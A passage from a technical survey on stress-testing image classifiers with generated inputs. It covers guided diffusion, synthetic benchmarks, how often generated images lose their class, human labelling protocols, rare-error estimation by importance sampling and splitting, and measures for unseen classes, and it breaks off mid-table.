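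This score differs from the relaxed posterior in Booth and colleagues' method. With the usual cross-entropy loss and no division by ‖∇S‖, the first term would correspond to weighting images by f(x)_y^(−s). At s = 1, an image whose correct class receives a probability of 0.0001 would get 100 times the weight of one with 0.01, although f misclassifies both. Booth and colleagues' weight stops rising once the classifier gives the requested confidence. RiskyDiff has no requested confidence, so its errors aren't necessarily confident ones.

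The validation images also determine which errors the method can find. The embeddings in step 1 resemble those images, so someone testing on a shifted target distribution would need images from it. Step 2 favours errors similar to those the classifier has already made. Reducing the validation set to a tenth of its size lowered the error rate only from 41.2% to 39.4%, but the errors may have been less varied, which the error rate does not measure.

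### How the settings affect the error rate

Yu and colleagues generated 20,000 ImageNet images for each of four classifiers, with s = 10 and λ = 0.0001. The error rates were 68.2% for DenseNet-121, 70.8% for EfficientNet-B2, 71.4% for ViT-B/16 and 71.5% for ResNet-50. On NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in different surroundings, they were between 39% and 41%. For ResNet-50 on NICO++, the paper also reports what happens when the guidance scale changes:

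| Guidance scale | Error rate on generated images |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 40.2% |
| 20 | 58.8% |
| 30 | 65.7% |
| 50 | 73.8% |

ResNet-50's error rate on real NICO++ photographs was about 17% in the surroundings it had trained on and 30% in new ones. A tester can make the classifier look better or worse than it is on real photographs by choosing s. The conformity weight λ has a similar effect. At s = 10, raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowered the error rate from 41.3% to 15.9%. The error rate on guided samples depends partly on the tester's settings, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails under p_gen, let alone under the target distribution.

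Above a scale of 20, Yu and colleagues found many more images that no longer showed the intended class, but they don't give a count. Without one, the 73.8% error rate is hard to interpret. If 30% of the images behind that figure had lost their class and all of them counted as errors, the error rate on the valid images would be about 63%. If 60% had, it would be about 35%. FID was little help in detecting the problem, since it rose only from 17.5 at s = 10 to 20.3 at s = 50.

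Results for the older methods also depend on who runs them. Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff succeeded against an ImageNet ResNet-50 99.8% of the time, but Yu and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.5% using the released code. For AdvDiffuser, which both groups reimplemented, the figures were 95.4% and 65.1% respectively. The papers give no explanation for these gaps, though differences in the generator, the classifier's weights or how repeated attempts were counted could contribute. Comparing two classifiers by their error rates on guided samples is therefore risky even at the same nominal settings, since the same s may steer samples more strongly towards one network's errors than another's.

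Testing the images on other classifiers gives some indirect evidence about whether their labels are correct. Three other networks got only 6% to 13% of the NICO++ images made to fool ResNet-50 wrong, so most of the images probably still show the intended class, and the mistakes are mostly specific to ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the other networks got 39% to 43% wrong. This result is harder to interpret, because the images may be difficult for every network or may no longer show the intended class.

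Yu and colleagues' own evidence about the labels comes from manual inspection and retraining. Adding RiskyDiff's images to the NICO++ training data raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.9% to 85.1%, while adding images from AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff lowered it to 81.5% and 80.1%. More wrong labels in the AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff images would explain this difference, but training can still raise accuracy when some labels are wrong, and those same labels would distort a test.

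### Test sets made without the classifier's gradient

Hofmeijer and colleagues observe that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing than for training. Existing synthetic test sets are mostly generated using prompts or fixed changes to the generator, so a tester can use the same images for every classifier.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to generate images of 113 kinds of object with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. Before filtering, a large CLIP model classified 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% of real ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that four chosen models all misclassified, and 4,835 remained after they checked the labels. ResNet-101 classified only 12.6% of these correctly, and a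 CLIP model that was not among the four classified 21.9% correctly.

The low accuracy results largely from this selection. When Zhang and colleagues selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, the second CLIP model's accuracy was even lower, at 11.1%. Using more models for the selection also makes the test harder, so the number of selecting models affects accuracy much as the guidance scale does. The vision-language models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA had to choose between the correct class and one plausible wrong class, so LLaVA's 49.7% accuracy is about chance.

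Graduate students first checked that each ImageNet-D image was valid and showed a single class. Crowd workers then answered whether they could recognise the named object in the image and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. The study used hidden control images to identify careless workers. The remaining 679 workers agreed with the labels 91% of the time on a sample of images, which leaves some doubt about roughly one label in eleven.

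In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) train small sets of extra weights that add a change such as snow, fog or a cartoon style to a diffusion model's images. Multiplying the weights by a larger number strengthens the change. The researchers avoid selecting images based on classifiers' mistakes. The benchmark has 14 kinds of change, 100 ImageNet classes and several levels of severity, so a tester can see at what level a classifier first fails on an image.

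Their generator also had to match ImageNet before they added any changes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the unchanged images generated from ordinary prompts, and 74% of those generated from text embeddings fitted to ImageNet's pictures of each class. The measured accuracy therefore depended on how they specified the class to the generator.

A filter reduced 420,000 generated images to 192,168 by comparing each one with its class name and with the unchanged version of the same picture. On images that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that had lost their class and 12% of the valid ones. A filter that used only CLIP's comparison with the class name removed 90% of those that had lost their class, but also 36% of the valid ones. Removing so many valid images is a serious flaw in a test, because it removes the difficult ones first and makes the classifier look more robust than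 it is. In a final check of 300 images, people judged three to be outside their class, so the true share could be as high as about 3%.

For the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer did better than the other networks at a low severity level but worse at high ones. For the cartoon style, many failures appeared abruptly at one level, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is arguably a reasonable description of the picture.

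Accuracy was lower on pictures of real weather than on generated ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ten kinds of object correctly classified 70% of real snow pictures, 66% of rain pictures and 63% of fog pictures (of which there were only 24). On the generated versions, its accuracy was about 95% up to a moderate severity and stayed above the real figures even at the highest severity. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real pictures, such as noise and objects partly out of view. That is plausible, but a classifier in use would face those difficulties along with the weather.

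### Comparing generated failures with the true ones

Unlike any of these image studies, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* measures how well the failures it finds represent all of the tested system's failures. The system is a simulated car crossing a junction while another vehicle approaches. The inputs are sequences of sensor errors, and a failure is a collision.

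The method simulates a batch of random sensor errors, keeps the tenth that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains a diffusion model on them. The model then generates new sequences, the simulator runs those, and the cycle repeats with a stricter threshold. This process doesn't use the driving system's gradient. Because the training doesn't correct for the repeated selection, the model could drift from the true distribution of failures. To check, the researchers ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks and collected at least 1,000 real failures for each direction of the other vehicle. They scored the generated samples by failure rate, density and coverage.

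| Direction of other vehicle | Failures in random simulation | Failure rate of samples | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model made failures about 147,000 times as common from the south, but only six times as common from the north. A higher failure rate can also come with lower coverage. From the north, the older cross-entropy method had a failure rate of 1.3%, higher than the diffusion model's, but a coverage of only 0.48. A tester who compared only failure rates would have chosen the method that missed more kinds of collision.

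The same check is practical for many image classifiers. The large CLIP model was wrong on about 5% of the unselected ImageNet-D images, so about 20,000 plain draws would yield 1,000 errors for comparison, if someone checked the labels. Yu and colleagues generated that many images for each ImageNet classifier.

### Guidance and MCMC compared

Guidance is much faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for large images. RiskyDiff took about nine seconds per image on NICO++, or 75 minutes for 500 images on one graphics card. If each slope calculation in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also took nine seconds and each step needed 20 of them, 2,000 steps would take 100 hours. But plain sampling is competitive when errors are common. RiskyDiff needed about 15 images per error at s = 0.1, compared with 2.5 at s = 10.

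MCMC has better fidelity than guidance because a converged chain samples a known distribution, although one based on p_gen, while guided samples follow no distribution that the tester has specified. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the tester can in principle correct for guidance with importance weights, because the shift at each step is known. If the shifts have fixed sizes δ_1 to δ_T, measured in standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(δ_1² + … + δ_T²). Fifty steps with a shift of half a standard deviation each give exp(12.5), or about 270,000, which reduces 20,000 images to an effective sample size below 0.1. RiskyDiff's samples can't be corrected this way because its update adds no fresh noise.

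It is less clear whether guidance or MCMC gives more diverse images. Each guided image starts from new noise, so guidance can't get stuck in one mode as an MCMC chain can. But a high guidance scale makes the images more alike, and the error predictor narrows the search further. A tester could start MCMC chains from guided images from many classes, which would combine varied starting points with a defined distribution but still require the full compute of MCMC.

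Guided diffusion and MCMC can both produce images that don't match their labels. In guided diffusion, the prompt gives each image an intended class, which is more convenient than excluding a class from the generator's training data, but guiding the image towards classifier errors can remove the features that make the label correct. MCMC has a similar problem with the 9s that people would read as 4s.

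## Labelling the samples and estimating error rates

The tester needs to know what a sampled image shows to tell whether the classifier got it wrong. This label can come from how the tester generated the image, from people, or from another model.

### Where labels come from

In software engineering, a test oracle is a mechanism that decides automatically whether a program's output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that when a program makes a test item by altering a text mechanically, comparing the two strings shows whether the alteration happened, but when a language model writes the item, someone has to read it. Similarly, for images, a renderer's scene description is a reliable label unless one object completely hides another, but a prompt or an excluded class gives only the label that the tester intended.

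Using another model as the judge reduces human labelling, but the model makes its own mistakes. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generated difficult pictures from edited captions, such as a dragonfly surrounded by tiny planets, and used an object detector to discard pictures without the named object. To check the detector, they showed people 699 pictures made without this filter. The detector's decisions matched the people's on 521. It rejected 99 pictures that did show the object and passed 79 that did not. Its reported precision was 84%, so about one in six of the pictures it passed lacked the object. The method then keeps the picture in each batch that is hardest for a classifier to label correctly. This probably raises the share of invalid pictures, because a picture without a dragonfly is hard to classify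 as a dragonfly.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, two annotators chose the same class for 74.0% of 1,057 images. Model labels matched the human class on 77.9% of the test images. The benchmark deliberately includes images on which the models disagreed, so these figures are probably lower than for ordinary photographs.

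### How often generated inputs lose their class

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. Each generator started from an input of known class, such as a 5 or a pizza, and altered it until the classifier's prediction changed. The researchers collected 100 images per generator for each digit dataset and 20 per generator for ImageNet, all of which the classifier appeared to misclassify. Two crowd workers then chose a class for each image or marked it as invalid, for example as "not a handwritten digit". The study involved 220 workers and excluded images if their two workers disagreed about validity.

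Most images were valid, but many had changed class. Sinvad alters a generative model's latent vector, and 90% of its SVHN images were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. That leaves about six real errors among the 74 images on which the workers agreed. Averaged over the five generators, 38% of valid SVHN images kept their class. On MNIST, DLFuzz, which makes small changes to pixels, preserved 99% of labels, compared with 58% for Sinvad. Small pixel changes can cause a misclassification without altering what a person sees. Changing the latent vector can turn a 5 into a valid 6, which the classifier then correctly labels as a 6.

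Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validity checks, both based on how well a VAE reconstructs an image. The checks matched human judgments 78% of the time overall. However, one generator drew plain black-and-white digits for SVHN, and the checks accepted at most 1% of these images, while people accepted 61%. The checks measure resemblance to the training data, so they are a poor choice for tests on shifted inputs. They also can't detect that a valid image has changed class.

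*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 raters. It used the same genetic algorithm to search the latent spaces of VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model. For the larger of two search steps, the table shows the number of apparent errors that kept their original class and that both raters considered valid.

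| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

These figures count images on which the raters disagreed as generator failures, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. In most of these tests, though, the raters confirmed fewer than half of the apparent errors. The diffusion model did much better on photographs than on digits, so a generator's results on one dataset are a poor predictor of its results on another. The strength of the search also matters. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that strong guidance in guided diffusion made more images stop matching their intended class.

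### A labelling protocol

The labels raters give depend on the question they are asked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that ImageNet's original annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label. The paper's own annotators instead chose among several candidates and labelled each distinct object. This matters for Sivakumar and colleagues' pictures because the edit that most often made a picture hard for all six selecting classifiers was adding a hot-air balloon. ImageNet has a "balloon" class, so a classifier that answers "balloon" may be correctly naming something in the picture.

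A reasonable protocol for generated images is:

1. Mix the apparent errors with real target images and with generated images that the classifier got right. Hide the intended class and the classifier's answer.
2. Ask what the image shows. With ten classes, list them all. With a thousand, list the intended class, the predicted class and several similar ones, in random order. Add "more than one of these", "something else" and "nothing recognisable".
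3. Tell raters to judge the class and not the realism. Dünkel and colleagues gave this instruction, began each class with a real photograph, and offered a "partly class" option for doubtful cases.
4. Have two people label each image independently, and a third where they differ. Include some images with obvious answers to identify careless raters, and repeat some images to see whether raters agree with themselves.
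5. Decide how to count disputed images before labelling starts.

Dünkel and colleagues treated an image as out of class if either of two annotators rejected it. That rule is sensible for cleaning a dataset, but an error rate should reflect uncertainty in the labels. If raters confirm 120 of 200 apparent errors, reject 50 and can't settle 30, the share of real errors is between 60% and 75%. For a test of unseen classes, the list of labels raters choose from must also include those classes, because otherwise raters will mark good images of them as "something else".

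### Why a gallery has no error rate

Suppose the tester now has a gallery of 2,000 confirmed confident errors. The distribution they came from is

p(z | u*) = p(z) · L(z) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(z) · L(z) dz,

where L(z) is the weight for matching the requested confidence. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. MCMC only compares the probabilities of two points, so Z cancels and the sampler never calculates it. But Z is the part that depends on how common the behaviour is. If one classifier makes a confident error on one input in a hundred and another on one in a million, a sampler that works well can fill the same gallery for both.

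The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to draw n inputs from p_gen without any search, count the errors, k, and divide k by n. When errors are rare, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√k, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this requires ten million draws for an error rate of one in 100,000.

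### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer draws if the tester knows roughly where the errors are. The tester draws latent vectors from a proposal distribution q that favours errors, and corrects for the unequal chances:

estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ h(z_i) · w(z_i), with w(z) = p(z) / q(z)

Here h(z) is 1 if g(z) is a confirmed confident error and 0 otherwise. These weights have the same form as those for reweighting existing labelled data, but the tester can calculate them exactly because p(z) and q(z) are known. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every error that p can produce.

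The tester can build a good q from a gallery by fitting a simple distribution r to the gallery's latent vectors and setting q = (1 − λ)r + λp. Including the λp term, which is called defensive sampling, keeps every weight below 1/λ.

For example, suppose all the errors in the gallery come from one region A of the latent space, which the generator enters once in 10,000 draws, and 30% of the images in A are confident errors. Their true rate is 0.3 × 0.0001, or 30 in a million. The tester draws 2,000 vectors, with r equal to p restricted to A and λ = ½. Inside A, r is 10,000 times p, so

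w = 1 / (½ · 10,000 + ½) ≈ 0.0002

Outside A, w is 2. About 1,000 draws land in A and about 300 of them are errors, so the estimated error rate is (300 × 0.0002) / 2,000, or 30 in a million, with a standard error of about 1.6 in a million. Plain sampling would need roughly 12 million draws for the same precision.

However, this precision applies only to errors in A. The other 1,000 draws contain no errors, so the error rate outside A is probably below 3 in 1,000, but that bound is a hundred times the estimate of 30 in a million. A single error among those draws would add 2/2,000 and raise the estimate to about 1,030 in a million. It is therefore better to report both the rate of the known kind of error and an upper bound on the rate of all others.

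Kim and colleagues learn q without a gallery, using the cross-entropy method. They tested three language models on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 versions of each problem made by changing names and numbers. The correct answer follows from the numbers, so no one has to label the problems. At the start, q makes all versions equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the procedure draws problems from q, weights each failure by p/q, and moves q a tenth of the way towards the weighted frequencies of the names and numbers in the failures.

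This method works when failures are concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling, but there was almost no gain where failures were spread out. On another problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, and their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. The precise estimates were mostly for rates of this size, well above the one in 100,000 (0.001%) in the paper's title. Where a model never failed in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could only give an upper limit of 0.00053%.

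Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated answers, and the gains usually grew with the number of votes because voting removes random mistakes. An image classifier has the advantage of normally giving the same answer every time. Kim and colleagues' q treats each name or number separately, which suits a renderer, whose settings have separate meanings, better than a GAN, where a kind of error may depend on many coordinates at once.

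### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, in the form known as splitting, reaches rare errors through a series of easier steps. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use it to estimate how often a simulated wireless network fails to recover. For a classifier, the tester could score each input by the confidence in its most likely wrong class and set increasing thresholds. The rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

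rate = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_K,

where p_k is the share of inputs past threshold k − 1 that also pass threshold k. At each stage the tester starts with M inputs, keeps those that pass and copies them at random until there are M again. The copies have to be different before the next stage. López and Azarbahram's copies diverge because the simulator continues each one with fresh random events. An image has no future to simulate, so the tester instead runs several MCMC steps from each copy and rejects any move that falls below the threshold.

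Take an error rate of 30 in a million again, now split into four stages with a probability of 0.1 each and a final one of 0.3. López and Azarbahram give an approximation for the squared relative standard error:

Σ (1 − p_k) / (p_k · M)

With M = 2,000, the squared relative standard error is (4 × 9 + 2.33) / 2,000, or 0.019, so the relative standard error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 1.7 million draws to match that precision. If each copy takes ten MCMC steps, splitting runs the classifier about 82,000 times. The approximation ignores the dependence between stages, so the actual standard error will be larger.

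Splitting needs no formula for q, and the inputs it ends with are roughly a random sample of the apparent errors. If raters confirm 60% of them, the tester can multiply the apparent error rate by 0.6 and get 18 in a million. But splitting can miss a kind of error if the early stages discard all the inputs that would have led to that kind.

### Ten samples per predicted class

A tester may want to know how often a classifier is right when it is confident. Booth and colleagues labelled ten confident samples for each predicted digit and averaged the results. This gives the average precision over predicted classes, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are right. It differs from accuracy among confident inputs as they occur, because the classifier may predict some classes far more often than others. The following made-up example has two classifiers, A and B:

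| Predicted class | Share of A's confident answers | A right | Share of B's confident answers | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 9 of 10 | 40% | 8 of 10 |
| Dog | 15% | 6 of 10 | 30% | 8 of 10 |
| Fox | 5% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 8 of 10 |
| Average over classes | | 60% | | 80% |
| Accuracy among confident inputs | | 82.5% | | 80% |

B looks much better on the class average, but A's confident answers are right slightly more often. A sampler makes this easy to overlook, because it can produce ten inputs that the classifier confidently labels "fox" even if the classifier gives that answer only once in 100,000 inputs.

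To correct for this, the tester draws a few thousand inputs from p_gen, runs the classifier and records the share π_c of confident answers that fall in each class c, which requires no labels. The accuracy is then Σ π_c · a_c, where a_c is the precision for class c. Labelling should focus mainly on the common classes, because labelling only ten cats gives a standard error of about 8 points in A's accuracy.

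### Intervals and sample sizes

For a proportion p̂ from n independent samples, the Wilson interval works well even when n is small or p̂ is close to 0 or 1:

[p̂ + c²/(2n) ± c · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + c²/(4n²))] / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers in this way, using 100 labelled images for each, and found accuracies of 0.80 and 0.72. If the images are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.63 to 0.80. The interval for the difference of 0.08 is about −0.04 to 0.20, so the data are compatible with no difference.

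To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between p_1 and p_2, each classifier needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

images. For 0.80 and 0.72 this is 443. With 100 images each, the chance of detecting it is only about one in four.

MCMC samples are not independent, so n should be the effective sample size. The tester should calculate it from the right-or-wrong labels rather than from the classifier's confidence, which may vary along a chain while the type of mistake stays the same. If the correlation between labels falls by 10% with each step, ten consecutive samples give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Labelling only every 50th sample avoids wasting the raters' time. Collecting 443 images this way takes about 22,000 steps, or seven hours at the speed of Booth and colleagues' MNIST sampler.

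### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

With 200 human labels a tester gets an unbiased but noisy estimate, and with 5,000 automatic labels a precise but possibly biased one. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the same choice for 100 human and 5,000 automatic labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. It uses the images with both kinds of label to measure the automatic labeller's bias, then subtracts that bias:

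θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ a(x̃_i) − (1/n) · Σ (a(x_i) − y_i)

Here a is 1 if the automatic labeller considers the classifier's answer right, y is the human verdict, the x̃_i are the N images with only automatic labels and the x_i are the n images with both. The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √(σ²_(a−y)/n + σ²_a/N),

where the σ² terms are the variances of a − y and of a.

Suppose the automatic labeller accepts 90% of the classifier's answers in both sets, but people accept only 82% of the 200 they check. The labeller and the people disagree on 24 images, 20 of which the labeller wrongly accepts. The automatic labels alone give a precise but wrong estimate of 90% ± 0.8 points. The corrected estimate is 82% ± 4.7 points, compared with 82% ± 5.3 points from the human labels alone. Although the labeller agrees with people on 88% of the images, using it saves only about 50 human labels.

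A poor labeller can even make the estimate worse. Going by Sivakumar and colleagues' counts, using their detector in this way to estimate the share of valid pictures would give a variance about 30% higher than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the automatic labels by a factor λ chosen from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the result as

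θ̂ = (λ/N) · Σ a(x̃_i) + (1/n) · Σ (y_i − λ · a(x_i))

Setting λ = 0 ignores the automatic labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. For the detector, the best λ is about 0.36, and an estimate using 100 human labels then has about the same variance as one using 116 human labels alone.

People must label a random sample of the images that the automatic labeller sees, because the bias correction will be wrong if they label only the suspicious ones. Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare, though. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 200 images will probably contain none. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses several automatic labellers, requests human labels more often where the labellers are uncertain, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This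 helps only if the labellers are uncertain about the images they get wrong. When a labeller confidently makes the same mistake as the classifier, people will rarely see the image.

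## Measuring how a classifier handles unseen classes

A classifier that can only output its known classes is always wrong about an unseen class, so the test measures which wrong answers it gives and the confidence it assigns to them. If a system acts on confident answers and passes the rest to a person, an uncertain mistake about a fox does little harm because a person reviews it, but the system will act on a confident mistake.

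### The procedure

The tester needs classes that were absent from training, and the simplest way to get them is to leave some out:

1. Choose the unseen classes and remove every training image that shows them, whatever its label. Deleting the class "bag" is not enough if some pictures labelled "dress" also show a bag.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining classes, and record its confidence on real test images of those classes for comparison.
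3. Build a generator of the unseen classes alone, preferably a separate one for each class. A single GAN trained on bags and sneakers also produces shapes between the two, which may belong to neither.
4. Draw images without requesting any confidence, and record the class and confidence that the classifier assigns to each.
5. Ask people to label a random part of the sample. If they would put an image in one of the known classes, it is not a valid example of an unseen class.
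6. Search for images with a high requested confidence, to see what the worst mistakes look like.

The tester can estimate rates under p_gen from the plain draws in step 4, but the search in step 6 only finds examples. Since the unseen classes come from an existing dataset, the tester has real images of them and should run those through the classifier too.

### Measures and a worked example

Suppose that a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses, and a tester generates 600 foxes and 400 deer. The system accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.9. The table of unseen class against assigned class might look like this, with the number of accepted answers in brackets:

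| Unseen class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 150 (30) | 430 (200) | 20 (0) | 600 (230) |
| Deer | 10 (0) | 90 (20) | 300 (150) | 400 (170) |
| Total | 160 (30) | 520 (220) | 320 (150) | 1,000 (400) |

The share accepted is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 43%. This interval applies only to this mixture of foxes and deer. A thousand more foxes would make the figure for foxes more precise but provide no information about badgers, so it is better to test many unseen classes with fewer images each. More than half of the accepted mistakes are in the "dog" column, so these mistakes matter most to users who rely on that label.

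The other two measures compare unseen classes with known ones. Suppose the classifier also receives 1,000 real test images of cats, dogs and horses:

| Confidence | Known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 800 | 400 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 300 |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 300 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unseen one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the two groups at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. If we treat images in the same row as ties, the AUROC is

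0.80 · (0.60 + 0.20) + 0.15 · (0.30 + 0.15) + 0.05 · 0.15 = 0.715

The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of images from unseen classes that pass a single threshold, set so that 95% of images from known classes pass. In this example, the threshold is 0.7 and the FPR@95 is 70%.

The harm that unseen classes do in practice depends heavily on how common they are, which neither measure reflects. If 5% of inputs belong to unseen classes like these, they account for 2.6% of accepted answers at the 0.9 threshold (0.05 · 0.4 / (0.05 · 0.4 + 0.95 · 0.8)). If half of the inputs do, they account for 33%.

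The tester can't learn from a generator how common unseen classes are, so they have to label a random sample of real target inputs. Some of these inputs will belong to classes that were missing from training, and the tester can count them directly. Other classes will be too rare to appear in the sample. The Good–Turing estimator puts the probability that the next input belongs to a class outside the sample at M_1/n, where n is the sample size and M_1 is the number of classes that occur exactly once. If ten classes occur once among 500 labelled inputs, the probability is about 2%. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimator to inputs with features. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so the tester has to use target data rather than the original test set.

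### Cones, digits and bags

Booth and colleagues ran three tests of this kind, all of them searches for a requested confidence of 1. In the CLEVR test with cones, they left out cubes, cylinders or spheres in turn and requested the missing shape. They had also run the same searches without cones, so we can compare the average confidence obtained:

| Requested answer | Without cones | With cones |
|---|---|---|
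| One cube | 0.929 | 0.983 |
| One cylinder | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| One sphere | 0.843 | 0.969 |

The sampler came closer to the requested confidence for cubes and spheres when cones were available. This may mean the classifier confuses cones with cubes and spheres more readily than it confuses the known shapes with each other. But the figures also depend on how well each chain converged, so they are weak evidence. A search for five cubes reached 0.921.

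One of the scenes that Booth and colleagues show from these searches contained no cone, so an unseen class did not cause the classifier's mistake on it. The classifier was only about 60% accurate on ordinary scenes, so a mistake on a scene with a cone may also be unrelated to the cone. A tester could check by replacing the cone with a known shape, rendering the scene again and seeing whether the mistake remains.

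An MNIST classifier was trained only on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9. Searches among the other digits found images that it labeled as each of these five, with average confidences between 0.976 and 0.995. Booth and colleagues thought few of the mistakes looked reasonable, and suggest that this is because the digits are visually distinct from one another.

For Fashion-MNIST, the classifier learned pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and the GAN learned T-shirts, trousers, coats, sneakers and bags. The averages were 0.991 to 0.995. Predictably, the classifier labelled some sneakers as sandals or ankle boots. It also confidently labelled various styles of bag as sandals, shirts and ankle boots, which is harder to explain.

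Like any gallery, these results show that such images exist but not how common they are. Classifying 10,000 ordinary samples from the GAN would have given an estimate of their frequency, and would probably have taken a few seconds.

It is also uncertain whether the generated images' labels are correct. The five-class clothing GAN had an FID of 33.1, the worst of the paper's Fashion-MNIST GANs, and it had to cover both sneakers and bags. An image halfway between a sneaker and a tall bag might look like an ankle boot to a person as well. Booth and colleagues don't report having independent raters label these images.

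### Did the test set miss the bags?

Booth and colleagues argue that sampling finds mistakes a test set misses. Their sampler easily found bags that the classifier labeled as ankle boots, but their confusion matrix for the Fashion-MNIST test set contains no such bags.

The paper does not specify which classifier produced the matrix, but it was almost certainly the one trained on all ten classes. The same appendix lists confident errors for all ten labels, with only three for trousers. The five-class classifier was not trained on trousers, so it would misclassify all 1,000 test images of them, and it would be surprising if only three of those errors were confident.

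If this is right, the matrix and the sampler were used to test different classifiers, and the difference between their results may have nothing to do with the testing method. A classifier trained on bags can label them "bag", so it is no surprise that it doesn't label them "ankle boot".

The right baseline is the five-class classifier's output on the 1,000 real bags in the test set. If it labels 20 of them as ankle boots with a confidence of 0.99, ordinary images are enough to reveal the problem. If it labels none that way, the rate among real bags is probably below 0.3%. The sampler may then have found a rare kind of bag, or the GAN may produce bags that differ from real ones. Plain draws from the GAN would help to tell which. If the classifier labeled 5% of those draws as ankle boots with the same confidence, but none of the real bags, the problem would be in the generator.

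### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

A ReLU network is built from linear steps and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most image classifiers of the 2010s were ReLU networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 along almost every straight line leading away from the origin.

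The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and that within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the input stays in one region for good. There, the score for class k is

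s_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Unless two classes are exactly tied for the largest v_k · x, the lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the confidence tends to 1. Suppose there are two classes, the lead is 0.5α and the constants cancel. The confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

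As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore also measured how the classifiers behaved. Their MNIST classifier gave these results on other kinds of image:

| Images | Average confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
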